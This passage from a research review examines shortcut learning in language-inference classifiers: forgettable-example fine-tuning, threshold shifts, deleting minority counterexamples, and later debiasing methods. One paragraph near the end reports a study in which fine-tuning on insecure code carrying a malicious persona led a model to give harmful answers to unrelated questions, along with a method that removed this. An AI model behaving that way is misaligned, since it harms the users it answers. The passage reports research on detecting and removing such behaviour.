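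Forgettables from the BiLSTM, which reads words in order, worked as well as those from the bag-of-words model. This suggests that the bag-of-words model doesn't work only because it ignores word order, which is what HANS tests. BERT's own forgettables helped somewhat less. When the researchers cut the bag-of-words set down to the size of BERT's, it still gave significantly better results, so the smaller number of BERT forgettables doesn't fully explain the gap. This supports their decision to use shallow models.

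The forgetting method's main advantage over its competitors was that it required less prior knowledge. Confidence regularisation, which makes a model less confident on examples that are easy for a biased model, reached 69.1% on HANS and kept MNLI accuracy at 84.3%. Its average of 76.7% is almost the same as the forgetting method's 76.8%, but it used a biased model built around word overlap.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment on the other two pairs of datasets, and with larger models. XLNet is another pre-trained language model, released in 2019. Every second phase in the next table used bag-of-words forgettables, and the changes are in percentage points.

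| Model | PAWS, before and after | Change on QQP | FEVER-Symmetric, before and after | Change on FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 34.5% → 48.8% | −1.9 | 57.7% → 61.0% | +1.1 |
| BERT large | 36.0% → 54.4% | −2.9 | 59.7% → 67.8% | −0.4 |
| XLNet base | 37.1% → 55.2% | −2.7 | 63.9% → 67.8% | +1.1 |
| XLNet large | 48.4% → 65.2% | −1.4 | 68.8% → 75.3% | +0.5 |

Every model improved on both challenge sets, and on FEVER, in-distribution accuracy usually did not fall. But the test sets are small. FEVER-Symmetric has 717 pairs, so BERT base's improvement amounts to about 24 more correct answers. PAWS has 677 pairs, and BERT base's accuracy on it after the second phase had a standard deviation of 5.2 points between runs.

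Larger models were also more robust to begin with. BERT large scored 70.6% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as BERT base after both phases. The second phase still helped the larger models, raising XLNet large's score from 76.1% to 83.1%.

If about 31% of the PAWS test pairs are paraphrases, as in the Quora part of PAWS overall, a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score roughly 70%, more than any model in the table. Some of the gain on PAWS could therefore come from answering "paraphrase" less often, without getting better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. On HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, a constant answer would score only 50%.

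### How much of the gain is a shifted threshold?

A model that scores poorly on HANS may still be able to distinguish the dataset's two classes. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues checked this by varying the probability threshold above which they counted BERT's answer as "entailment". BERT already separated the classes after the first phase, but only at a very high threshold. After the second phase, the best threshold was about 0.5.

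Suppose the first-phase model gives entailment a probability of 0.99 for a pair that is entailment and 0.90 for one that isn't. With a threshold of 0.5, it calls both of them entailment and gets half of such pairs right. With a threshold of 0.95, it gets all of them right. Subtracting a constant from the model's log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), has the same effect as raising the threshold. The log-odds of 0.95 are about 2.94, and subtracting this from both predictions' log-odds turns 0.99 into 0.84 and 0.90 into 0.32. A threshold of 0.5 now classifies both correctly, although the model ranks the pairs as before and has learned nothing new about word order.

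The researchers call this better calibration. Calibration usually means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, which is a stricter condition than having the best threshold at 0.5.

Moving the threshold by hand would not fully replace the second phase. Finding the right threshold for HANS would require labelled pairs on which the overlap shortcut fails, and that threshold might work badly on MNLI. The second phase makes a similar correction using only the original training data.

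Results on the MNLI development pairs also suggest a general shift away from "entailment". The table compares BERT before and after training on the bag-of-words forgettables, separately for pairs with above-average and below-average word overlap.

| MNLI development pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, high overlap | 89.9% | 85.1% |
| Entailment, low overlap | 76.0% | 73.4% |
| Non-entailment, high overlap | 85.5% | 86.9% |
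| Non-entailment, low overlap | 84.6% | 85.0% |

Accuracy on entailment pairs with low overlap fell by 2.6 points after the second phase. Removing the overlap shortcut alone should have raised it, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on those pairs. All four changes are in the direction one would expect if the model had become less likely to answer "entailment". Accuracy fell further on entailment pairs with high overlap (4.8 points), so the shortcut probably weakened too. The pattern was the same on QQP, where accuracy fell on paraphrases at both levels of overlap and rose slightly on non-paraphrases.

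### Where the method failed

The model fine-tuned on bag-of-words forgettables did not improve on three other tests of robustness:

- **Stress tests**, which alter inference pairs, for instance by adding irrelevant phrases or spelling mistakes.
- **Adversarial NLI**, whose pairs people wrote specifically to fool existing models.
- **MNLI-hard**, which keeps the MNLI test pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis.

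Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suspected that the shallow models capture strong shortcuts such as word overlap well but miss weaker ones that depend on the hypothesis alone. To test this, they trained a BiLSTM on the hypotheses without the premises and used its forgettable examples for the second phase. BERT's accuracy on MNLI-hard then rose from 76.5% to 78.0%, averaged over five runs.

The method doesn't require a description of the shortcut, but the choice of shallow model affects which shortcuts the second phase corrects. The researchers needed to know about the hypothesis-only shortcut to choose a model that worked on MNLI-hard, so the claim that the method needs no prior knowledge is only partly true.

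The first failure on MNLI-hard is also a little surprising, because the negation shortcut hardly works among the bag-of-words forgettables and so would hardly have helped BERT in the second phase. Perhaps MNLI-hard depends more on other cues in the hypothesis, or perhaps a short second phase on data without the correlation between negation and label is not enough to undo what the model learned in the first.

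### Training on forgettable examples alone

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tested whether the hard examples are enough without the first phase of training. They fine-tuned BERT on the forgettable examples alone and compared the results with those from random subsets of the same size.

| Training set | Pairs | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's own forgettables | 17,748 | 49.6% | 37.9% |
| Random | 17,748 | 74.7% | 50.8% |
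| BiLSTM forgettables | 46,740 | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Random | 46,740 | 78.8% | 51.3% |
| Bag-of-words forgettables | 63,390 | 68.2% | 55.4% |
| Random | 63,390 | 79.9% | 51.8% |
| All training data | 392,703 | 84.5% | 63.1% |

On MNLI, training on forgettable examples worked far worse than training on random pairs. BERT scored 11.7 points lower with the bag-of-words set than with a random set of the same size, so it evidently learns much of the task from examples that a shallow model finds easy.

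The HANS results are more mixed. Training BERT on either shallow model's forgettables gave slightly higher accuracy than training it on the same number of random pairs, which left it close to chance. But training on the full dataset beat every subset by at least 7.7 points, even though the full dataset contains all the biased examples. Removing all the easy examples therefore lowered BERT's accuracy on both test sets.

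Forgettable examples work much better when the model trains on all the data first. Training on the same 63,390 pairs gave 55.4% on HANS without that first phase and 70.5% with it. The difference was larger for BERT's own forgettable pairs, at 37.9% and 68.9%. Since 37.9% is well below chance, a model trained only on those pairs tends to choose the wrong label on HANS. Wrong training labels may be part of the reason, since MNLI probably has more doubtful ones (about 22,000) than BERT has forgettable pairs.

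The shifted threshold may explain why such poor training material could help in a second phase. A model that already separates the HANS classes does not need to learn the task from the forgettable examples, only to become less confident in its shortcut. Even a set with many wrong labels might have that effect if the shortcut no longer predicts the label in it.

### Later methods

Most later methods keep the easy examples in training while emphasising the hard ones. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a first model briefly, collected the examples it misclassified, and trained a second model on the full dataset with those examples repeated several times. On a version of MNLI grouped by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation, accuracy on the worst group rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%.

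The method trained without group labels but needed them to choose its settings. On the bird photographs with spurious backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when Liu and colleagues tuned for the worst group. It was 62.5% when they tuned for average accuracy, below the 72.6% from ordinary training. The forgetting method also has settings to choose, such as the length and learning rate of its second phase.

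Up-weighting hard examples can also help when those examples don't contradict a shortcut. In the bird photographs, the misclassified set included waterbirds on water, which fit the shortcut but belong to the rarer class. Leaving them out of the up-weighted set reduced worst-group accuracy to 80.7%.

Minimax training adjusts the weights continually, instead of choosing a fixed set of hard examples. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, trained BERT alongside a small auxiliary network, which assigns a weight to each example. BERT tries to minimise the weighted loss, and the auxiliary network tries to maximise it:

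min_θ max_φ Σᵢ g_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here f_θ is BERT, g_φ is the auxiliary network and ℓ is the loss on one example. The auxiliary network does best by giving high weights to examples that BERT still gets wrong. One of MNLI's few full-overlap counterexamples, "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", received a weight of about 3.4, while the average was about 2.

Korakakis and Vlachos add a constant to every example's weight so that easy examples always count. When they removed the constant, allowing weights to fall to zero, accuracy dropped from 83.6% to 80.1% on MNLI and from 72.8% to 69.9% on HANS. This agrees with the results of training on forgettable examples alone, which also show that a model needs to keep seeing some easy examples, even when the goal is robustness.

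A more recent successor, InterpoLL, changes the easy examples instead of their weights. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) count an example as minority if a very small model misclassifies it. Whenever BERT trains on a majority example, they mix that example's internal representation with that of a minority example with the same label. This makes the shortcut a less reliable guide. The minority example contributes at most half of the mixture, so the original example still has some influence.

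| Method, with BERT base | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, as reported by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | 83.1% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 48.8% |
| Minimax, as reported by Korakakis and Vlachos | 83.6% | 72.8% | 87.9% | 53.7% |
| InterpoLL, as reported by Korakakis and colleagues | 84.6% | 75.6% | 89.8% | 56.9% |

InterpoLL also did better on broader tests. It raised accuracy on the MNLI stress tests from 62.9% to 66.5%, while minimax training and Just Train Twice left accuracy almost unchanged. On GLUE-X, a collection of test sets from other domains, InterpoLL gained 3.1 points over ordinary training, compared with 0.6 for minimax. Large gains on HANS from up-weighting hard examples therefore do not necessarily carry over to other kinds of distribution shift.

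Small differences between papers' results may not be meaningful, because even the baseline varies. Ordinary BERT scored 34.5% on PAWS in the forgetting paper, 36.0% in the minimax paper and 33.8% in the InterpoLL paper.

Knowing the shortcut can still help a great deal. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) used bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. A method that could choose from ready-made edits to both features raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%, while one that had to discover its own edits reached only 67.7%. A language model can supply some of this knowledge. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used one to suggest possible shortcuts in MNLI, checked which of them the classifier relied on, and used those to divide the training data into balanced groups for debiasing. The debiasing improved accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points.

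For larger language models, simply adding misclassified examples may not improve out-of-distribution accuracy. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 10,000 inference pairs. They then replaced up to 500 pairs per label with ones the fine-tuned model got wrong, and repeated the fine-tuning. Average accuracy on six difficult out-of-distribution sets was 59.4%, compared with 59.6% without the replacement. They inspected 50 of the misclassified pairs by hand and judged 54% of the labels to be wrong, compared with 4% in the original data.

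Choosing pairs the model was uncertain about worked better, raising accuracy to 61.1%, and 24% of the labels were wrong. When a strong model confidently disagrees with a label, the label is often wrong, which is another reason to look for hard examples with a weaker model. But neither selection method made up for the accuracy lost through fine-tuning itself, since GPT-4o-mini had scored 64.8% on the same sets beforehand.

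Reinforcement learning is a partial exception to the finding that models need easy examples. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) used a method that samples several answers to each problem and learns from the differences in their scores. If every answer is correct, there is nothing to learn, so easy problems quickly stop being useful. Training the language model Qwen3-4B on the hardest tenth of a set of school maths problems improved its accuracy by 34.2 points, compared with 29.5 for a random tenth and 3.5 for the easiest. The model already had the relevant skills, so this training resembles the second phase of the forgetting method more than training on forgettable examples alone. However, there is very little evidence on distribution shift. On a harder competition with 15 questions, the model trained on hard problems solved six, one more than before training.

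## What happens when minority examples are deleted from the whole training set?

If a model resists a shortcut because some training examples contradict that shortcut, deleting those examples should make the model worse where the shortcut fails. Two studies tested this on models closely related to BERT, and both found a large effect. After the deletions, models that had partly resisted the word-overlap shortcut scored close to chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random examples did almost no harm.

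### Deleting high-overlap counterexamples from MNLI

Tu and colleagues studied why pre-trained models do better on HANS than models trained from scratch. When they trained BERT on MNLI from random weights, it scored 49.9%, about chance. Pre-trained BERT scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large, a larger, similar model pre-trained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

Pre-training text may be varied enough for a model to handle sentence patterns absent from its fine-tuning data. If so, deleting rare fine-tuning examples, such as MNLI's 727 non-entailment pairs with full overlap, should do little harm. But pre-training may only make a model better at learning from such examples, in which case deleting them should do a lot of harm.

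Tu and colleagues sorted MNLI's non-entailment pairs by word overlap and deleted growing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. They then fine-tuned several models on the remaining pairs and averaged the results over five random seeds. Accuracy on HANS fell as they deleted more of these counterexamples, but stayed at its original level when they deleted equal numbers of random pairs as a control. With 6.4% removed by overlap, most of the pre-trained models were near chance and did no better than models without pre-training. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest. Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training does not let a model extrapolate to patterns missing from its fine-tuning data.

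The result does not show that the 727 pairs alone are responsible. They make up only 0.2% of MNLI, so the 6.4% deletion also removed many other pairs. Tu and colleagues describe the 6.4% once as a share of the training data, which would be about 25,000 pairs, and once as a share of the counterexamples, which would be about 17,000 if "counterexamples" covers all non-entailment pairs. Either way, most of the deleted pairs had at least one hypothesis word missing from the premise. A model may learn to resist the shortcut partly from these near-counterexamples, which are much more common than the 727 pairs.

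The random control also doesn't correct for the change in label balance, but that change can't explain much of the fall. Deleting only non-entailment pairs raises entailment's share of the data from 33.3% to about 35.6%, which could make a model more likely to answer "entailment" regardless of overlap. That shift raises the log-odds of entailment by only about 0.1, while moving a prediction from 10% to 50% takes an increase of 2.2.

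Accuracy on the different parts of HANS also suggests that the counterexamples matter. HANS has three kinds of pairs:

- **Lexical overlap:** the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, like the pair about the president and the doctor.
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. For example, "The manager saw the tourists" appears inside "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", but does not follow from it.
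- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are rearranged pairs, and BERT scored 75.8% on that part of HANS. It scored 59.1% on the constituent pairs and 52.7% on the subsequence pairs, where chance is 50%. The rearranged pairs may simply be easier, but one would expect this pattern if BERT learned mainly from the counterexamples it had.

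BERT also learns slowly from these examples. Tu and colleagues found that its training loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Its accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off around the tenth epoch, compared with the fifth for MNLI as a whole. Deleting counterexamples may therefore do little harm in a short training run, because the model would not have learned much from them.

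### Deleting 228 pairs from QQP

In a second experiment, Tu and colleagues deleted far fewer examples. They had noticed that pre-training helped less on PAWS than on HANS, and suspected that PAWS needs more counterexamples. To check, they trained models directly on up to 11,990 pairs from each challenge set. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but reached only about 90% on PAWS even with all the pairs. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS. QQP has fewer than 250 non-paraphrase pairs whose two sentences use the same words, and BERT trained on it scored only 36.1% on PAWS.

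Training on other datasets at the same time, including MNLI and HANS, raised this to 45.9%. Tu and colleagues then deleted the full-overlap counterexamples from either QQP or MNLI to see whether the improvement depended on them.

| Deleted pairs | Number | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.3% | 45.9% |
| Random QQP pairs | 228 | 91.3% | 44.3% |
| QQP counterexamples | 228 | 91.3% | 38.2% |
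| Random MNLI pairs | 727 | 91.4% | 45.0% |
| MNLI counterexamples | 727 | 91.3% | 44.3% |

The 228 counterexamples are about 0.06% of QQP, yet deleting them lowered the PAWS score by 6.1 points more than deleting random pairs did. The standard deviation between runs was below one point in both conditions. Accuracy on QQP did not change, so testing only on QQP would have missed the drop. This is stronger evidence about full-overlap pairs in particular than the MNLI experiment provides, because nothing else was deleted.

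Deleting MNLI's counterexamples made no clear difference on PAWS, although they contradict a shortcut very similar to the one PAWS tests. Removing all of HANS from the extra training data lowered the score by only 0.6 points. BERT evidently needed counterexamples from the task it was tested on, and the other datasets helped it make better use of them.

Like the forgetting method's gains, a drop in accuracy on PAWS or HANS could come partly from a shifted decision threshold, with the model still ranking the pairs as well as before.

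### Deleting everything that looks anti-biased

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, deleted far more examples, for a different purpose. They wanted harder benchmarks, and argued that filtering biased examples out of a dataset leaves subtler biases that are difficult to detect. They therefore did the reverse, training on the biased part of a dataset and testing on the part that contradicts the biases, which they call anti-biased. They used RoBERTa-base to make the split in three ways:

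- **Hard-to-learn examples:** an example counts as anti-biased if its confidence score is among the lowest.
- **Partial input:** the score is the same, but it comes from a model that sees only the hypothesis, or only the first question of a QQP pair.
- **Cluster minorities:** an algorithm sorts the training examples into ten clusters according to the model's internal representations of them. The most common label in each cluster counts as biased and the others as anti-biased. A test example goes into the cluster of the training example closest to it.

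Reif and Schwartz adjusted the first two methods so that all three deleted the same number of examples. For MNLI, they deleted 82,829 pairs, or 21% of the training set. That is more than a hundred times the number of full-overlap counterexamples. They trained RoBERTa-large on the remaining examples and compared it with a model trained on a random subset of the same size. The table gives averages over three runs.

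| Training pairs | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% |
| Random 79% | 90.3% | 99.8% | 55.7% |
| Biased 79% | 88.4% | 99.8% | 2.9% |

The 88.4% is an average over all three ways of splitting the data, while the HANS results in that row are for the cluster method only. Removing a random fifth of MNLI made little difference, but when RoBERTa-large was trained without the cluster method's minority examples, it predicted "entailment" for nearly every HANS pair.

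For PAWS, Reif and Schwartz used a different set of pairs, based on Wikipedia. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the non-paraphrases was 13.4% after random deletion and 4.9% after the cluster deletion. The drop was smaller than on HANS, but it could not have exceeded 13.4 points.

Ordinary accuracy fell so little partly because most of the validation pairs are biased too. About 21% of the MNLI validation pairs counted as anti-biased under each method. Averaged over the three methods, accuracy on these pairs fell by 13.7 points, which alone would lower overall accuracy by about 2.9 points. Overall accuracy actually fell by 2.0 points, so the models must have become slightly better on the biased pairs. Relying more heavily on a shortcut can improve a model's accuracy on the majority, which offsets part of its loss on the minority.

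### Are cluster minorities more important than hard examples?

Reif and Schwartz repeated the experiment on QQP and on two inference datasets designed to contain fewer biased examples, Adversarial NLI and WANLI. A language model wrote the pairs in WANLI, and people then revised them. The table gives RoBERTa-large's average accuracy on the anti-biased test examples across all four datasets.

| Deleted examples | Trained on all data | Trained on biased part | Fall in points | Fall as a share of original accuracy |
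|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-learn | 38.5% | 30.1% | 8.4 | 22% |
| Partial input | 63.2% | 47.0% | 16.2 | 26% |
| Cluster minorities | 62.5% | 30.0% | 32.5 | 52% |

Deleting cluster minorities caused a fall almost four times as large in points as deleting hard-to-learn examples did, and more than twice as large in relative terms. The falls for DeBERTa-large, a similar but generally more accurate model, were close to these, at 11.8, 15.4 and 31.1 points.

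This suggests that hard examples are not simply minority examples. But the comparison is not entirely direct, because each method also chose its own test set. Even when trained on all the data, RoBERTa-large got only 19.7% of the hard-to-learn test examples right on WANLI and 14.8% on Adversarial NLI. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Many mislabelled test examples could produce such low scores, and removing similarly mislabelled examples from training could offset some of the harm from removing hard ones.

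The cluster method tends to exaggerate the damage instead. On MNLI and QQP, deleting the minority examples leaves only one label in each training cluster, which creates a nearly perfect shortcut. Every anti-biased test example has a different label from the rest of its cluster, so a model that learned only which label belongs to which cluster would get them all wrong. RoBERTa-large scored 31.3% on this part of QQP, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

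HANS is a more independent check, because McCoy and colleagues wrote its templates without reference to these clusters. The cluster method doesn't measure word overlap either, so its design doesn't guarantee a fall in accuracy on HANS. Accuracy on HANS non-entailment still fell by 53.6 points, which suggests that the damage is real. But the HANS comparison leaves out the hard-to-learn split, so it can't confirm that deleting hard examples is less harmful than deleting cluster minorities.

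### Missing examples or a stronger correlation?

Deleting counterexamples prevents the model from learning from them and also makes the shortcut more reliable in the remaining data. Removing random examples as a control does not separate these two effects, because it leaves the correlation between the shortcut and the label about as strong as before.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give a formula that shows how large the second effect could be. They study an ideal classifier that matches its training distribution exactly. They assume that, once the label is fixed, the shortcut feature *s* is independent of the content that matters for the label. The classifier's log-odds for a label are then the log-odds justified by the content, plus

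λ(s) = log [P(s | label) / P(s | other label)].

By McCoy and colleagues' counts, full overlap occurs in about 1.65% of MNLI's entailment pairs and 0.10% of its non-entailment pairs, which makes λ about 2.8. If the content of a full-overlap pair justified only a 10% probability of entailment, the ideal classifier would give it 65%. If nine-tenths of the counterexamples were missing from training, λ would rise to about 5.1 and the probability to 95%.

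While some counterexamples remain, λ is a fixed amount that a higher threshold for answering "entailment" could correct for. Once none remain, λ is infinite, and the ideal classifier answers "entailment" for every full-overlap pair, regardless of content. Matton and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that every value of the shortcut occurs with every label in training. Real networks are less extreme because they also learn from similar pairs, including those with slightly less overlap.

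Researchers could separate the two effects by deleting supporting pairs along with the counterexamples. Deleting half of MNLI's 261 counterexamples and half of its 2,158 supporting pairs would leave λ almost unchanged. If accuracy on HANS still fell, the number of counterexamples would matter independently of λ. Neither study reports this comparison. The distinction may not matter much to anyone deciding what to delete from a dataset, because deleting only the counterexamples always has both effects.

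In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected chest X-rays so that every image of an enlarged heart was taken from the front and every normal image from the back, leaving no counterexamples. The images were real and kept their original disease labels. The model reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern, but only about 40% when the pattern was reversed, which is below chance for two classes. Training loss fell normally throughout, so there was no sign of the problem during training.

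### Putting some of the examples back

Reif and Schwartz also trained RoBERTa-large with 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% and 70% of the deleted cluster minorities returned to the training set. Returning 20% recovered about half of the accuracy lost on the anti-biased test set. Returning more helped much less, and even at 70%, accuracy stayed below the level reached with the full training set.

On MNLI, the full gap was 21.4 points, between 50.5% and 71.9%. If MNLI followed the general pattern, restoring the first fifth of the deleted examples recovered about 10.7 points, and restoring the other four-fifths recovered about the same amount. On average, an example from the first fifth therefore recovered about four times as many points as one from the rest.

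A fifth of the deleted MNLI pairs is still more than 16,000, so this result does not show that a few hundred counterexamples are enough. The cluster minorities probably contradict many different patterns, and each pattern may need its own counterexamples. The 228 QQP pairs all contradict the same shortcut, which may be why such a small number had a measurable effect.

Another experiment in *Stable but Wrong* supports the idea that the choice of examples matters more than their number. Zhang and colleagues taught an image classifier a false association by adding a fixed patch to images of one class in CIFAR-10. Retraining it with extra examples chosen to contradict the association reduced the error more than retraining it with the same amount of general data. The researchers already knew what the error was, so they did not have to search for the right examples.

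### Debiasing when no minority examples remain

Reif and Schwartz then applied two debiasing methods to the MNLI and QQP training sets without the cluster minorities.

The first method, self-debiasing, gives less weight to examples that are easy for a biased model trained on very little data, such as 2,000 MNLI pairs for three epochs. The second keeps only the most ambiguous third of the training examples, as Swayamdipta and colleagues had done with complete datasets.

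| Training method | MNLI, anti-biased pairs | QQP, anti-biased pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Biased part, ordinary training | 50.5% | 31.3% |
| Biased part, self-debiasing | 50.7% | 33.1% |
| Biased part, most ambiguous third | 51.4% | 32.5% |
| All data, ordinary training | 71.9% | 73.5% |

The gaps were 21 and 42 points, and neither method recovered more than two points. Reweighting can make rare examples count more only if they are in the training set. Reif and Schwartz did not test the forgetting method this way, and deleting minority examples from only its second phase is a milder intervention.

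If nothing in the training data contradicts a shortcut, the information that it is wrong has to come from somewhere else. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supplied that information in words. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples that fit two rules equally well. For instance, the inputs 5 and 9 gave the answer 7, which is both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. The rules disagree on other inputs, such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model followed the first rule in 65.3% of such cases and the second in 34.7%.

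The researchers then added a written hint about which number mattered. Their training loss rewarded the model for giving the right answer after a correct hint, and penalised it for giving the same answer after a misleading one:

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋).

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, L₊ and L₋ are the losses with the correct and misleading hints, and λ and γ are weights (this λ is unrelated to the one for word overlap). With no hints in the test questions, the model followed the intended rule in 96.3% of cases when this was the first rule and in all cases when it was the second. Just including the correct hint in the training prompts gave 54.2% and 51.6%. The method can therefore replace missing counterexamples in a simple case, but whoever writes the hints has to know the shortcut.

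Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, tried to avoid this requirement. Their main example is a dataset of insecure code in which every example also reflects a malicious persona. A model fine-tuned on it starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally.
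2. In each weight matrix that changed, find the strongest single direction of change, described by two unit vectors *u* and *v*.
3. Start again from the original model, and remove the part of every gradient *g* that points in this direction: g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

This removed all the misaligned answers from a 32-billion-parameter coding model, which kept 98% of its performance on the fine-tuning task. The method relies on the unwanted factor dominating the changes in the weights, while the task is spread over many directions. That assumption may be realistic for a persona, which accompanies the task without helping to solve it. But word overlap helps to solve most MNLI examples, so it could be much harder to separate from the task.

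### Evidence from large language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either deletion experiment on a large language model. The results for BERT and RoBERTa may not carry over, because newer models can often do the task before any fine-tuning. Stacey and colleagues found that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash averaged 76.9% on six difficult inference test sets before fine-tuning and 65.9% after fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs. DeBERTa-large scored 48.4% on the same sets after training on all of SNLI. For a model like Gemini, counterexamples in the fine-tuning data may matter more for preserving what the model can already do than for learning the task.

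Large models still use the overlap shortcut after ordinary fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both scored at least 92% on MNLI, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailment half of HANS. RoBERTa-large, with about a twentieth as many parameters, scored 56.5% after training on all of MNLI. A small sample of MNLI contains very few counterexamples to the shortcut, which might explain the difference, but the models and training methods also differ. Adding written hints to the training loss raised the scores to 47.5% and 50.3%.

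In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on maths, question answering and instruction-following. An artificial shortcut, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answers, affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. Accuracy was often lower at 90% than at 10%, but on some maths tasks it stayed about the same or rose slightly. Even at 90%, a tenth of the examples lacked the shortcut, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of deleting all such examples.

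The closest comparison comes from *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025), which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on different amounts of MNLI, then continued its training on pairs written by another copy of Llama-2-7B. In one version of this synthetic data, every entailment pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs with rearranged words fell towards zero as training on this version continued. Most of the starting models had already trained on MNLI pairs, so earlier exposure to counterexamples did not protect them.

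But this was a more extreme change than deleting counterexamples. In the synthetic data, full overlap identified every entailment pair, so the model could get every label right without learning anything else. In MNLI, more than 98% of entailment pairs lack full overlap, and a model would still have to learn to recognise them after the counterexamples were deleted. Zhang and Pavlick also used unfiltered synthetic data, which kept a small share of full-overlap counterexamples, and this did not consistently harm performance on HANS.

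## Does the forgetting method still work when minority examples are left out of its second phase?

Rajaee and colleagues tested the forgetting method on MNLI, leaving the most relevant counterexamples to the shortcut out of its second phase. The models kept between 59% and 83% of their improvement on non-entailment pairs in HANS. If the second phase worked by showing the models more counterexamples, it should have failed without them. However, the models had already seen every deleted pair in the first phase.

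### Four deletions from the second phase

Rajaee and colleagues used the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa and averaged their results over three random seeds. A bag-of-words model gave them about 66,000 forgettable pairs, slightly more than the 63,390 in the original work. They deleted one of four subsets from these pairs and ran the second phase on the rest:

- 782 non-entailment pairs with full word overlap, like the difficult half of HANS
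- 6,350 non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap, including the 782
- 1,801 entailment pairs with at most 20% overlap
- 482 entailment pairs with no overlap, which are part of the 1,801

The 782 HANS-like pairs make up 1.2% of the second-phase set, and the 6,350 pairs make up 9.6%. Tu and colleagues counted only 727 full-overlap counterexamples in all of MNLI, so the two teams must have matched words differently.

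| Model and second phase | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS, overall | Non-entailment gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no second phase | 98.5% | 29.3% | 63.9% | – |
| BERT, all forgettables | 91.8% | 55.9% | 73.8% | 100% |
| BERT, without the 782 | 93.2% | 50.3% | 71.7% | 79% |
| BERT, without the 6,350 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 72.3% | 82% |
| BERT, without the 1,801 | 91.9% | 55.4% | 73.7% | 98% |
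| BERT, without the 482 | 92.1% | 55.5% | 73.8% | 98% |
| RoBERTa, no second phase | 98.5% | 48.2% | 73.3% | – |
| RoBERTa, all forgettables | 88.1% | 69.7% | 78.9% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, without the 782 | 92.1% | 66.1% | 79.1% | 83% |
| RoBERTa, without the 6,350 | 95.9% | 60.8% | 78.4% | 59% |
| RoBERTa, without the 1,801 | 89.8% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 95% |
| RoBERTa, without the 482 | 88.6% | 69.5% | 79.1% | 99% |

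The last column gives each improvement as a percentage of the full method's improvement. For example, the full second phase raised BERT's non-entailment accuracy by 26.6 points. Without the 782 pairs, the improvement was 21.0 points, or 79%.

Rajaee and colleagues conclude that eliminating minority examples does not affect how well debiasing methods generalise with respect to the overlap bias. They also conclude, more modestly, that these examples do not play the primary role. The table supports the modest conclusion, since more than half of the gain remains in every case. But it also shows that the 782 pairs have an effect far out of proportion to their number. If every pair in the second phase contributed equally, deleting 1.2% of them would reduce BERT's gain by about 0.3 points. The actual reduction was 5.6 points, about 18 times as much.

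With only three runs per condition, some of the differences could be chance. BERT's 5.6-point fall is large compared with the spread between runs, which was 1.3 points with all the forgettables and 2.0 without the 782. RoBERTa's 3.6-point fall after the same deletion is less certain, because its results without the 782 varied by 4.0 points. Its 8.9-point fall after the larger deletion is well outside the spread. It is unclear why the larger deletion hurt RoBERTa so much more than the smaller one but made no further difference to BERT.

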